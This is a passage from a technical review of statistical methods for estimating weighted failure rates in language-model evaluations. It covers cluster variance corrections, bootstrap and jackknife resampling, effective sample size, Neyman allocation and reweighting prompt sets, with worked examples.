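A mixed model is an alternative to Miller's clustered formula that gives each cluster its own random shift, with one variance for all the shifts. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the two methods agree when every pair of questions within a cluster is equally related. When some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, whereas the mixed model's single variance is only an average.

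### Few clusters or one heavy cluster

A cluster-robust variance is computed from G squared sums, one per cluster, and is unreliable when G is small. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) that about 50 clusters are needed. It puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, which corresponds to 88% to 92% coverage for 95% intervals. Case 1 with paraphrases has 200 clusters, well above 50, but no more than five of them contain an ordinary failure, so the number of clusters is too lenient a test when failures are rare.

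One dominant cluster makes the variance estimate unreliable even in a large set, because its leverage shrinks its own residuals. Suppose an evaluator samples ten business customers of a chat service and weights their prompts by traffic. One customer has half the total weight and a failure rate of 20%. The other nine share the remaining weight equally, and each has a failure rate of 2%. The weighted failure rate is 11%.

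MacKinnon and colleagues describe three corrections, CV1, CV2 and CV3, which extend HC1, HC2 and HC3 to clusters. For a weighted rate, the CV corrections depend only on the number of clusters and on H_g, the share of the total weight in cluster g.

| Version | Change to the sum of z_g² | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | none | 4.7 |
| CV1 | multiply by G/(G − 1) | 5.0 |
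| CV2 | divide each square by 1 − H_g | 6.5 |
| CV3 | divide each square by (1 − H_g)², multiply the sum by (G − 1)/G | 8.7 |

Without the large customer, the rate would be 2% instead of 11%, so an error of 8.7 points is more plausible than one of 5.0. Most software reports CV1. CV3 performs better in the simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues review, although tests based on it sometimes reject too rarely. Analysts usually also replace the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten clusters. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that this is not enough when clusters are few or very unequal, and proposes measures of cluster leverage to detect the problem.

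MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a further check in most regressions. It keeps every cluster and multiplies all of a cluster's residuals by the same random sign, which preserves the relationships within the cluster. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) adds versions that first adjust the residuals with the jackknife, partly because the older versions build on CV1.

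When one of ten customers has half the weight, no correction can extract much information from the sample. It is better to ask whether a repeat of the study could have missed that customer. If the evaluator would always include it, the customer forms its own stratum and contributes variance only through the prompts sampled within it. The variation between customers then comes from the other nine.

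### Several responses to one prompt

With K responses to each of n equally weighted prompts, Miller's two-part variance becomes

variance = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/K) / n

More responses per prompt shrink only the within-prompt part of the variance, because they add no information about other prompts. To estimate the within-prompt variance, the evaluator averages K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over the prompts. To estimate the between-prompt variance, the evaluator subtracts 1/K of the within-prompt variance from the variance of the p̂ᵢ. In a stratified sample, the evaluator does this separately in each stratum.

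The between-prompt share of the total variance is the correlation ρ between two responses to the same prompt. Using K responses per prompt instead of one multiplies the standard error by √[(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K], which never falls below √ρ. Case 1 has only one response per prompt, so ρ is unknown, but if it is the same in both strata, this formula gives the possible gains for assumed values of ρ.

| Standard error in Case 1, percentage points | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
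|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two responses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Five responses | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited responses | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Five times as many prompts, one response each | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the same number of responses, new prompts are always at least as good as repeated runs of existing ones, but they may cost more to collect. In a July 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job site Indeed estimated ρ for the effect of asking small models to reason step by step on two subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. With five runs per question, the estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89. The company suggests starting with three to five runs, partly so that the evaluator can estimate ρ and decide whether more runs are worthwhile.

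Using several paraphrases of each prompt adds a third variance component. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation between items, between wordings of an item and between repeated runs. With G items, m wordings of each item and K runs of each wording, the item component shrinks as G grows, the wording component as G × m grows, and the run component as G × m × K grows. More runs under one setting do not reduce the effect of the choice of temperature or scoring method, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes between settings.

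Miller advises against removing within-prompt variance by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose its words less randomly. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This moves the within-prompt variance into the between-question variance, which triples from 1/12 to 1/4 and which more responses cannot reduce.

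The evaluator also has to say what counts as a failure. One example in the red-team paper is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports results for 328 held-out prompts with five responses sampled per prompt. For four of the prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but the card does not give the numbers needed to compute it.

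The evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating the two variance components separately. If they divide each prompt's weight equally among its responses and treat the prompt as the cluster, the standard error includes both. This method suits a sample of prompts but not a fixed prompt set.

### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by imitating the repetition of the study. For a stratified sample of clusters it has four steps.

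1. In each stratum, draw as many clusters as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, giving every cluster the same chance.
2. Bring along all the prompts and responses of each drawn cluster with their original weights. A cluster that comes up twice enters twice.
3. Recompute the weighted failure rate, including the sum of the weights in the denominator.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the resulting rates.

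Indeed's post tested several ways of resampling repeated runs. Each setting had 2,000 simulated studies and a true single-run accuracy of 70%. These are the results for nominal 95% intervals with 200 inputs and five runs per input.

| Resampling method | Coverage | Average width, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Draw inputs, keep all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Draw inputs, then draw runs within them | 98.9% | 7.8 |
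| Draw inputs, keep one random run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Reduce runs to the most common answer, then draw inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 |

Drawing runs within inputs counts the model's randomness roughly twice, because the original runs already contain it. Keeping one run gives the error of a study with one run per input, although the estimate uses five. These differences are unusually large because the simulated ρ was only about 0.025. The last method fails because it estimates how often a majority vote is right. This could seriously distort a safety evaluation, since a model that fails 20% of the time on every prompt would have a failure rate of about 6% after a majority vote over five responses.

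A common error is to draw prompts with probability proportional to their weights and then take the plain average. Each draw is a failure with probability p̂, so with 1,000 draws the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/1,000. That is 0.34 percentage points for Case 1 and 0.55 for Case 2, whereas the stratified formula gives 0.44 and 0.27. The frequency formula with rescaled weights gives nearly the same results as this method, and a million draws would reproduce the far too small figure of 0.011 points for Case 1. An analyst who draws in proportion to the weights and also applies them in step 3 gets the rate wrong as well, with estimates centred on about 1.0% in Case 1 and 0.6% in Case 2 instead of 1.18% and 3.18%.

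An evaluator can legitimately use weights to rebuild the population. *Bootstrap inference for the finite population total under complex sampling designs* (2019) generates artificial populations from the sample and then applies the original sampling design to each. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) does the same for draws with unequal probabilities and recomputes the weights after each draw. In Case 1, the evaluator could copy every risky prompt 40 times and every ordinary one 1,960 times, then draw 500 from each stratum. The second step matters because it gives each artificial study only 500 ordinary prompts, each with a weight of 1,960, as in the original sample.

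The resampling also has to be done separately within each stratum. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares two bootstraps that follow the survey design with the traditional one that ignores it, using the AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes. For Case 2, drawing from all 1,000 prompts at once would give 0.32 percentage points, the figure for independent draws, instead of 0.27.

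The jackknife replaces random draws by a fixed series of omissions.

1. Leave out one cluster and multiply the weights of the other clusters in its stratum by m_h/(m_h − 1), so that they still represent the whole stratum.
2. Recompute the weighted failure rate and note the squared difference from the full-sample rate.
3. Do this for every cluster in turn. Multiply the squared differences in each stratum by (m_h − 1)/m_h and add them all up to obtain the variance.

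In the original Case 1, where every prompt is its own cluster, leaving out an ordinary failure lowers the rate by 0.194 percentage points, and leaving out an ordinary acceptable response raises it by 0.002. The jackknife variance, summed over all 1,000 omissions, equals the stratified variance without the finite-population correction, and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Without strata, the jackknife is the CV3 estimator.

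Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Indeed's post recommends it more broadly, but reports almost the same coverage for simple accuracy with a normal approximation (94.7%) as with the cluster bootstrap (95.2%). For a weighted rate with known weights, the cluster formula is quicker. Resampling is more useful when the evaluator has estimated the weights and needs to recompute them for each resample.

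### Replicate weights and the Rao–Wu bootstrap

Instead of building thousands of new files, an evaluator can store each resample as a column of replicate weights. A prompt's replicate weight is its original weight times the number of times its cluster came up, so it is 0 if the cluster is absent. Anyone can then compute the weighted rate once with the main weights and once with each column. In the general form given by *Sample designs and replicate weights*, a chapter of an online textbook on survey analysis in R,

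standard error = √(α Σᵣ αᵣ(p̂ᵣ − p̂)²)

where p̂ᵣ is the rate from column r, and the constants α and αᵣ depend on the method. For an ordinary bootstrap with B columns, α is about 1/B and every αᵣ is 1. The file must state the constants, because treating jackknife columns as bootstrap columns would give a standard error that is far too small.

To protect respondents, survey organisations often publish replicate weights instead of stratum and cluster labels. An AI company could do the same with logged conversations, but the protection would be incomplete. Prompts in the same cluster have zero weights in the same replicates, so a determined reader could work out which prompts belong together.

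The plain bootstrap underestimates the variance in strata with few clusters. Resampling m_h clusters with replacement from stratum h gives (m_h − 1)/m_h of the correct variance. With 500 clusters the variance is 0.2% too small, but with two it is 50% too small, which makes the standard error 29% too small. Rao and Wu's 1988 rescaling bootstrap corrects this. *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) gives the simplest version, which draws m_h − 1 clusters with replacement from each stratum and multiplies their weights by m_h/(m_h − 1). Drawing one cluster fewer raises the variance by the same factor, which corrects the underestimate.

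With two clusters in a stratum, the Rao–Wu method picks one at random, doubles its weight and drops the other. Balanced repeated replication makes these choices systematically. With seven strata, there are 128 ways to choose one cluster from each, but a balanced set of eight is enough. Fay's variant keeps both clusters and multiplies their weights by, for example, 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 2, then enlarges the squared differences to compensate. This is useful when failures are rare, because every replicate includes every failure.

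The basic rescaling treats the clusters as draws with replacement. *Function on Scalar Regression with Complex Survey Designs* (2025) uses an extension, the Rao–Wu–Yue–Beaumont bootstrap, that handles clusters drawn without replacement and several stages of sampling. This bootstrap computes an adjustment for each stage and multiplies the original weight by all of them. To apply it, an evaluator who samples users, then conversations within users, needs the selection probabilities at both stages.

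### Clusters and weights in evaluation software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that computes confidence intervals and significance tests from a table of evaluation results. Its function cluster_ci resamples whole clusters, which suits repeated responses and questions that share a passage. The table has columns for the item, the model, the score, an optional subset and the number of the repeated response, but none for weights. The call shown on the *evalci* package page takes only scores and cluster labels. The example command for *EVALSIG*, a tool for deciding whether a new model version is good enough to release, has a cluster option but no weight option. Survey packages such as R's survey and srvyr accept weights, strata and clusters together.

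Some algebra can make up for a missing weight column. For n prompts, the evaluator replaces each outcome by

uᵢ = p̂ + n × wᵢ(yᵢ − p̂)/W

The plain average of these values is p̂, and applying Miller's unweighted clustered formula to them gives exactly the weighted cluster-robust variance. In Case 1, an ordinary failure becomes 1.95 and a risky one 0.05, so the software must accept scores outside the range from 0 to 1. A cluster bootstrap of the uᵢ gives nearly the same standard error if there are many clusters of similar size. Neither calculation uses the strata, so for Case 2 without paraphrases both would give a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points rather than 0.27.

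## Effective sample size and the choice of sampling rates

Evaluators whose software has no weight column can also keep the ordinary formula p(1 − p)/n and replace n with the effective sample size, which is the size of an equally weighted sample that would give the same precision. The usual approximation comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. It depends only on the weights, so an evaluator can compute it before the model has answered any prompts.

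### Kish's formula

Suppose the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance σ², whatever their weights. The variance of the weighted rate is then σ² × Σ wᵢ²/(Σ wᵢ)². An equally weighted sample of size m has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In Case 1, the squared weights sum to 500 × 40² + 500 × 1,960² ≈ 1.92 billion. Dividing 1,000,000² by this sum gives 520. The same calculation for Case 2 gives 610. *weightflow* (2026), which describes an R package for survey weighting, gives the formula as n divided by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The weights in Case 1 average 1,000 and each is 960 above or below that average, so the coefficient is 0.96 and the divisor is 1.92.

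Putting 520 and 610 into the ordinary formula gives standard errors of 0.47 percentage points for Case 1 and 0.71 for Case 2. The stratified formula gave 0.44 and 0.27. The standard error based on Kish's effective sample size is therefore slightly too large in Case 1 and more than two and a half times as large as it should be in Case 2.

### Weights that are related to outcomes

The problem is that Kish's formula assumes a common variance. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for correcting biased samples, states that the formula assumes weights and outcome are uncorrelated, a situation known as "haphazard weights". That assumption is reasonable if, for example, an evaluator reweights a prompt set to match the languages in deployment and the model fails about equally often in all of them. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) counts it as an advantage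 that the formula doesn't depend on the outcome, since a planner can use one figure for every quantity in the study. But an evaluator who oversamples risky prompts does so because the weights will be related to the outcomes.

The next table splits the variance by stratum, in squared percentage points.

| Contribution to the variance | Kish's formula | Stratified formula |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, risky | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
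| Case 1, ordinary | 0.2240 | 0.1904 |
| Case 2, risky | 0.0062 | 0.0419 |
| Case 2, ordinary | 0.4988 | 0.0324 |

Kish's formula uses the same outcome variance, p(1 − p) = 0.031, for every prompt in Case 2. The ordinary prompts failed only once in 500, so their outcome variance is about 0.002, one fifteenth of that value. Each ordinary prompt also has nine times the weight of a risky prompt, and the formula squares the weights, so nearly all of the computed variance comes from the ordinary stratum, where the common variance is least accurate. Replacing the common variance with the actual squared residuals, as the sandwich estimator does, reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.32. Allowing for the fixed number of prompts per stratum reduces it to 0.27. In Case 1, the ordinary stratum's outcome variance is 0.0099 and the common value is 0.0117, so assuming a common variance causes little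 error.

Effective sample size can also be calculated directly from its definition, as the size of the simple random sample that would match the stratified standard error. This gives about 610 prompts for Case 1 and about 4,150 for Case 2. Kish's formula cannot give 4,150, because its result never exceeds the number of prompts tested. Under the formula, any departure from equal weights therefore counts as a loss. The University of Michigan's *Loss in Precision of Estimate Due to Weighting in Household Surveys* presents the formula as a measure of that loss, and notes that it does not apply to surveys of institutions or businesses, where unequal weighting can be efficient. Case 2 resembles a business survey in that most of the variation is in a small group that the evaluator can identify beforehand.

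### The optimal allocation

The best way to divide a fixed number of prompts among strata follows from the stratified variance. Write aₕ for a stratum's share of the log times the standard deviation of its outcomes, (Nₕ/N) × Sₕ. Apart from a term that does not depend on the allocation, the variance is Σ aₕ²/nₕ, and one more prompt in stratum h lowers it by

aₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1))

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that giving each successive prompt to the stratum with the largest such gain produces the best allocation for every budget. When no prompt can profitably move to another stratum, the sample sizes are very nearly proportional to aₕ. This is the Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's paper of 1934:

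nₕ = n × aₕ / Σ aₖ

In Case 1, a is 0.02 × 0.300 = 0.0060 for the risky stratum and 0.98 × 0.0995 = 0.0975 for the ordinary one, so the risky stratum should make up 5.8% of the sample. The table below compares this allocation with the equal split and a proportional sample, treating the observed failure shares as the true ones.

| Allocation | Prompts, risky / ordinary | Expected failures | Kish's effective sample size | Standard error, percentage points |
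|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, proportional | 20 / 980 | 12 | 1,000 | 0.34 |
| Case 1, equal | 500 / 500 | 55 | 520 | 0.44 |
| Case 1, optimal | 58 / 942 | 15 | 974 | 0.33 |
| Case 2, proportional | 100 / 900 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| Case 2, equal | 500 / 500 | 151 | 610 | 0.27 |
| Case 2, optimal | 533 / 467 | 161 | 570 | 0.27 |

The equal split lost precision in Case 1. An optimal sample of about 560 prompts would have given the same standard error as the 1,000 that the evaluator tested, and adding one ordinary prompt to the equal split improves precision as much as adding about 260 risky ones. In Case 2 the equal split is almost optimal, and a proportional sample would need about 3,070 prompts to match it. Kish's effective sample size is a poor guide to choosing sampling rates, since it is highest for the proportional sample in both cases, even though that sample is the least precise of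 the three in Case 2.

The difference arises because, when failures are rare, the best sampling rate for a stratum is roughly proportional to the square root of its failure rate, which is close to the standard deviation of the outcomes. In Case 1, risky conversations fail ten times as often as ordinary ones and should be sampled about three times as heavily, but the equal split sampled them 49 times as heavily. In Case 2, they fail 150 times as often and should be sampled about 10 times as heavily, which is close to the equal split's ratio of 9.

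The number of failures found is also a misleading target. In Case 1, the equal split yields more than four times as many failures as a proportional sample but has the larger standard error, because most of the extra failures come from a stratum that makes up 2% of traffic.

An evaluator may still have good reason to test 500 risky prompts. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the risky stratum's 10% failure rate is 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 points with 58. The larger sample also provides more examples for people who want to fix the model. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising one average can leave too few prompts for groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they advise minimum quotas for each stratum. Prices can also change the best allocation. If a prompt in stratum h costs cₕ to run and grade, the best nₕ is proportional to aₕ/√cₕ, so a stratum whose prompts are four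 times as expensive because of review should get half as many, relative to the rest, as it otherwise would.

Evaluators can also use Neyman's rule to distribute repeated responses over a fixed prompt set. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, treats each question as a stratum. The evaluator runs every question a few times, estimates the standard deviation of its results, and allocates the remaining runs in proportion to these estimates. For a weighted failure rate, the evaluator would first multiply each standard deviation by the prompt's weight.

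### Choosing rates from a pilot

The formula uses standard deviations that the evaluator does not know yet. The evaluator can estimate them from a small pilot in each stratum, but the resulting allocation can be badly wrong when failures are rare. At the 0.2% failure rate of Case 2's ordinary stratum, a pilot of 50 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would allocate every remaining prompt to the risky stratum.

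Morikawa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in a simulation with five strata, whose error rates ran from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. They divided the mean squared error of the estimate by that of the ideal allocation, so 1 is best. The results below cover total budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels.

| Method | Range of relative error |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 |
| Pilot, then estimated Neyman allocation | 3.8–37.9 |
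| Re-estimate after every label, then pick the largest apparent gain | 4.7–78.8 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 |

The same pattern appeared in a test on real data, which used a classifier's mistakes on online comments from the CivilComments dataset. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation assigned 703 to the 20% of comments on which the classifier was least confident, while the method in the third row assigned 1,506. That method's relative error also grew with the number of labels, from 1.8 at 100 to 33.6 at 2,000, because it kept assigning labels to the wrong strata.

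The paper's proposed method, TS-Neyman, accounts for uncertainty in the variance estimates. Before each new label, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then samples from the stratum where the drawn variance implies the largest gain. A stratum with few observations has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance will sometimes be high enough to earn it another label. The method's guarantees hold only for large samples. It also needs each result before it can choose the next prompt, so it is less suited to evaluations run in large batches.

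Equal allocation beat both plug-in methods at every budget in these tests. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Cai and Rafi (2024), that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced design. It also describes a method from *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) that avoids the pilot. A cheaper surrogate model first answers the inputs, and the variation in meaning among its answers determines both the strata and their shares of the labels. The reported label budget excludes the cost of the surrogate's answers.

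An evaluator with only two strata and a rough idea of the failure rates does not need these methods. If the guess for the ordinary stratum in Case 1 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the rule would have given a sample of 80 risky prompts instead of 58, and the standard error would still have been 0.33 points.

### Pinterest's sampling of platform content

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of risk-based sampling in regular use, though for social media posts rather than prompts to a language model. It describes a Pinterest system that has run daily for more than a year and estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. A language model labels the sampled items, so its mistakes add a separate source of error.

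The probability of drawing item j is proportional to

(views of j) × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, γ controls how strongly the score affects sampling, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's probability above zero. In production γ is 1. With pⱼ for the probability of drawing item j and yⱼ for its label (1 for a violation), the estimate is

Σ (views of j) × yⱼ/pⱼ divided by Σ (views of j)/pⱼ

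summed over the draws. This is a weighted failure rate in which item j has a weight of its views divided by pⱼ. The views cancel, so the weight depends only on the risk score and is roughly proportional to 1/sⱼ when γ is 1. The variance formula is the linearised one for draws with replacement. An evaluator with a deduplicated log could do the same by using the number of times a prompt occurs in place of views.

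Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so the researchers tested the method on an artificial population of 300,000 items in which violations made up about 0.5% of views. For each value of γ, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items.

| γ | Violations among sampled items | Kish's effective sample size, share of n | Interval width, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
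| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

The 5% and the 1.00 follow from the simulation's settings. Between γ = 0 and γ = 2 the intervals became narrower even though the effective sample size fell by more than 90%. Violations supply most of the variance, and the higher exponents brought more of them into the sample, each with a smaller weight. At γ = 4 this stopped working, because an item with a score of 0.1 then has 10,000 times the weight of an item with a score of 1, and a handful of such items dominated each estimate. The average estimate was also 7.5% off, which the researchers attribute to the ratio being unstable at such a small effective sample size.

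The best exponent depends on what the score means. If sⱼ were an accurate probability of violation, the square-root rule would give γ = 0.5. The artificial scores separate violations from other content much more gradually than true probabilities would, so higher exponents did better.

For planning, Dobi and colleagues suggest using the effective sample size in the ordinary formula, provided that violations are rare and the weights do not vary too much. In their simulation, this method would have predicted intervals about 50% wider at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but they were actually 46% narrower. The predicted interval at γ = 1 is nearly three times as wide as the actual one. Setting a minimum effective sample size still helps guard against extreme weights, and the researchers use it that way. They advise choosing the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

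Another simulation tested what happens when the risk model goes out of date. The researchers made the scores less able to separate violations from other content and left everything else unchanged.

| | No drift | Moderate drift | Severe drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among sampled items | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Kish's effective sample size, share of n | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Interval width, relative to no drift | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.63 |
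| Bias, relative to the true rate | −0.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |

The estimates stayed accurate because the sampling probabilities were still known. The effective sample size did not reflect the loss of precision, and even rose slightly under severe drift. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also track the number of violations found.

In production, sampling by views and risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The paper concludes that fewer labels are needed for a given interval width. The simulation makes this likely, but the increases in the share of violations do not establish it on their own, since in Case 1 failures increase fourfold and the standard error is also larger. Comparing interval widths in production would show whether the conclusion holds.

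### Cheap predictions in the estimate

A risk score can also enter the estimate itself. Suppose the evaluator has a predicted failure probability fᵢ for every conversation in the log, perhaps from a small classifier or from an older model's record on similar prompts. The difference estimator averages the predictions over the whole log, then uses the tested prompts to correct them:

difference estimate = (1/N) × [Σ fᵢ over the log + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample]

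The second sum corrects for the predictions' errors on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as they were not fitted to the sampled outcomes. Its variance is that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with yᵢ − fᵢ in place of yᵢ, so the variance is small when the predictions are close to the outcomes.

Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, shows that the difference estimator and the Hájek estimator work on the same principle. Both adjust the Horvitz–Thompson estimate using a random quantity whose true average is known and which tends to be too high or too low when the estimate is. The Hájek estimator uses the sum of the weights, which should equal N, and the difference estimator uses the weighted sum of the predictions, which should equal their total over the log. If the prompts in Case 2 had been drawn independently,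 using the two strata's failure rates as predictions would have reduced the standard error from 0.32 points to 0.27, the same gain that fixed strata provide.

Predictions that distinguish prompts within a stratum can help more. Suppose that in Case 1 a classifier selects 3% of the ordinary conversations, on which the model fails 25% of the time, and that the model fails on 0.26% of the rest, so the ordinary stratum's overall failure rate is still 1%. With 500 prompts per stratum, using these predictions in the difference estimator lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.40 percentage points. Using them to guide the sampling instead lowers it much further, to 0.21 points. To do this, the evaluator treats the classifier's selection as a third stratum and applies Neyman's rule, which allocates 90 risky prompts, 190 selected ordinary prompts and 720 other ordinary prompts.

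The two uses can be combined, since Neyman's rule also applies to the differences yᵢ − fᵢ. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model grades every item and people review some of them. In one example, the automated grades matched human grades much more closely in one stratum than in the other, and setting each stratum's review rate by how closely they matched cut the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9% compared with a uniform rate.

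### Active sampling and its failure case

Active statistical inference extends this to single items by giving each its own inclusion probability, which is higher where the prediction is likely to be wrong. For yes-or-no outcomes, one common rule makes the probability proportional to the smaller of fᵢ and 1 − fᵢ. When failures are rare, this rule favors prompts with higher predicted failure rates more strongly than Neyman's square-root rule does. A prompt with a predicted failure rate of 10% is ten times as likely to be sampled as one at 1%, compared with about three times under Neyman's rule.

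Most work in this area uses independent draws, which make the sample size random. Skalnes and Oberst attribute the advantage of their fixed-size design to the average prediction error. If the predictions are too low on average, each additional item in the sample tends to raise the estimate, so a random sample size adds noise. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the inclusion probabilities, the two designs are equally precise.

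The experiments used samples of 100 to 1,000 items from several datasets. With the predictors from earlier work, the fixed-size active design estimated approval of Joe Biden and of Donald Trump in a Pew survey with a typical error 9% to 10% smaller than that of a simple random sample. Predictors trained on California data overestimated income by 8% to 29% in four other states, but the design's typical error was still 15% smaller than that of a simple random sample in every state.

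Inaccurate predictions can make the active design worse than simple random sampling. Skalnes and Oberst deliberately distorted the Pew predictions, so that a prediction of 50% became 95%. The sampling rule then seldom picked the respondents whose answers were hardest to predict, and those it did pick had large weights. For Biden, the active design still beat simple random sampling by 11%. For Trump, where the average prediction was 65% and the true approval rate was 30%, its typical error was 86% larger than that of simple random sampling, although the estimates remained unbiased in principle.

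Skalnes and Oberst recommend active sampling unless the predictor is very biased. If it is, they recommend either simple random sampling or a different predictor for the inclusion probabilities. A predictor for a new language model could have this problem, because its training data come from older models that may have failed on different prompts. Mixing the active probabilities with a uniform rate limits the effect of the bias. The exact fixed-size method can also need a lot of memory, because it stores a table with one entry for every combination of item and place in the sample. For 1,000 prompts from a log of a million conversations, that is a billion entries, or about 8 gigabytes. Sorting the log into a few strata by predicted risk and fixing the number of prompts in each gives much of the benefit, and the stratified formula then gives the standard error.

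## Weights and grades that are themselves estimated

In Cases 1 and 2 the evaluator set the sampling rates, so the weights are exact. An evaluator who adapts an existing prompt set has no sampling rates and must estimate the weights from information about the target population. The outcomes are usually estimates too, because automated graders make mistakes.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification sorts the prompts into cells after they have been collected and gives every cell its share of the target.

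1. Choose characteristics that the evaluator can observe in both the prompt set and the target, such as topic or language, and sort the prompts into cells.
2. Find each cell's share of the target.
3. Give every prompt a weight equal to its cell's share divided by the number of prompts in the cell.
4. Compute the weighted failure rate.

The result is the average of the cells' failure rates, weighted by each cell's share of the target, which is how Lee writes the estimator. It has the same form as the stratified rate in Case 2, where the random draw made the tested prompts representative of their stratum. With a ready-made prompt set, the evaluator has to assume that the prompts in a cell fail as often as the target's prompts in the same cell.

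*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification to correct the mix of difficulty in a rewritten benchmark. Rewriting the original prompts in different styles sometimes fails, and because success depends on a question's difficulty, the rewritten set may contain too many easy questions. The researchers sort the original prompts into ten groups by their average score across all evaluated models, then weight the rewritten prompts so that each group has its original share.

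Finer weighting cells can correct for more differences but leave fewer prompts in each cell. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what coding agents do with what they report, using probes about individual pieces of task information. The most important pieces made up 56.7% of those eligible but 63.4% of those probed. The original weights corrected only for the category of information and ranged from 1.01 to 1.82. Adding importance to the weighting produced 20 cells, the smallest with 17 probes, and weights from 0.88 to 2.38. The main gap grew by 0.0085, which the paper reports as a sensitivity check beside the original result.

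Evaluators can also use cells to correct for prompts they could not run or grade. Lee describes the survey version, which divides the weights in each cell by the cell's weighted response rate. If a tenth of the long conversations time out, the weights of the remaining long ones are divided by 0.9. This works if the conversations that timed out would have failed as often as the others in their cell.

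### Raking and probability ratios

Evaluators often know the target's share of each language and each topic but not of every combination. Raking uses only these separate totals.

1. Start with the sampling weights, or with 1 for every prompt if there are none.
2. Multiply the weights within each category of the first characteristic so that its shares match the target.
3. Do the same for the second characteristic, which usually disturbs the first.
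4. Repeat until all the shares match.

Lee notes that raking avoids the problem of empty cells but can produce highly variable weights. This can happen, for example, when a set of 500 risky and 500 ordinary prompts is raked to a target that is 10% risky and 60% English, and few of the ordinary prompts are in other languages.

| Prompts | Number | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
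| Risky, English | 300 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| Risky, other languages | 200 | 0.39 | 7.7% |
| Ordinary, English | 450 | 1.28 | 57.7% |
| Ordinary, other languages | 50 | 6.46 | 32.3% |

Fifty prompts now have almost a third of the weight, and Kish's effective sample size is 350, compared with 610 when only the risky share has to match. The separate totals for risk and language don't determine how the two combine, so raking takes their association from the prompt set. If that association is different in the target, the 2.3% for risky English prompts will be wrong.

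With many characteristics, or with the full text of the prompts, an evaluator can model the probability ratio directly.

1. Combine the prompt set with a sample of target prompts and label each prompt by its source.
2. Train a classifier to predict the source.
3. Weight each prompt in the set by its predicted probability of coming from the target, divided by its predicted probability of coming from the set.
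4. Compute the weighted failure rate and inspect the prompts with the largest weights.

The relative sizes of the two samples scale every ratio by the same factor, which cancels in the weighted rate. A classifier that nearly always tells the two samples apart is a bad sign, because it means that few prompts in the set resemble the target, and those few get most of the weight.

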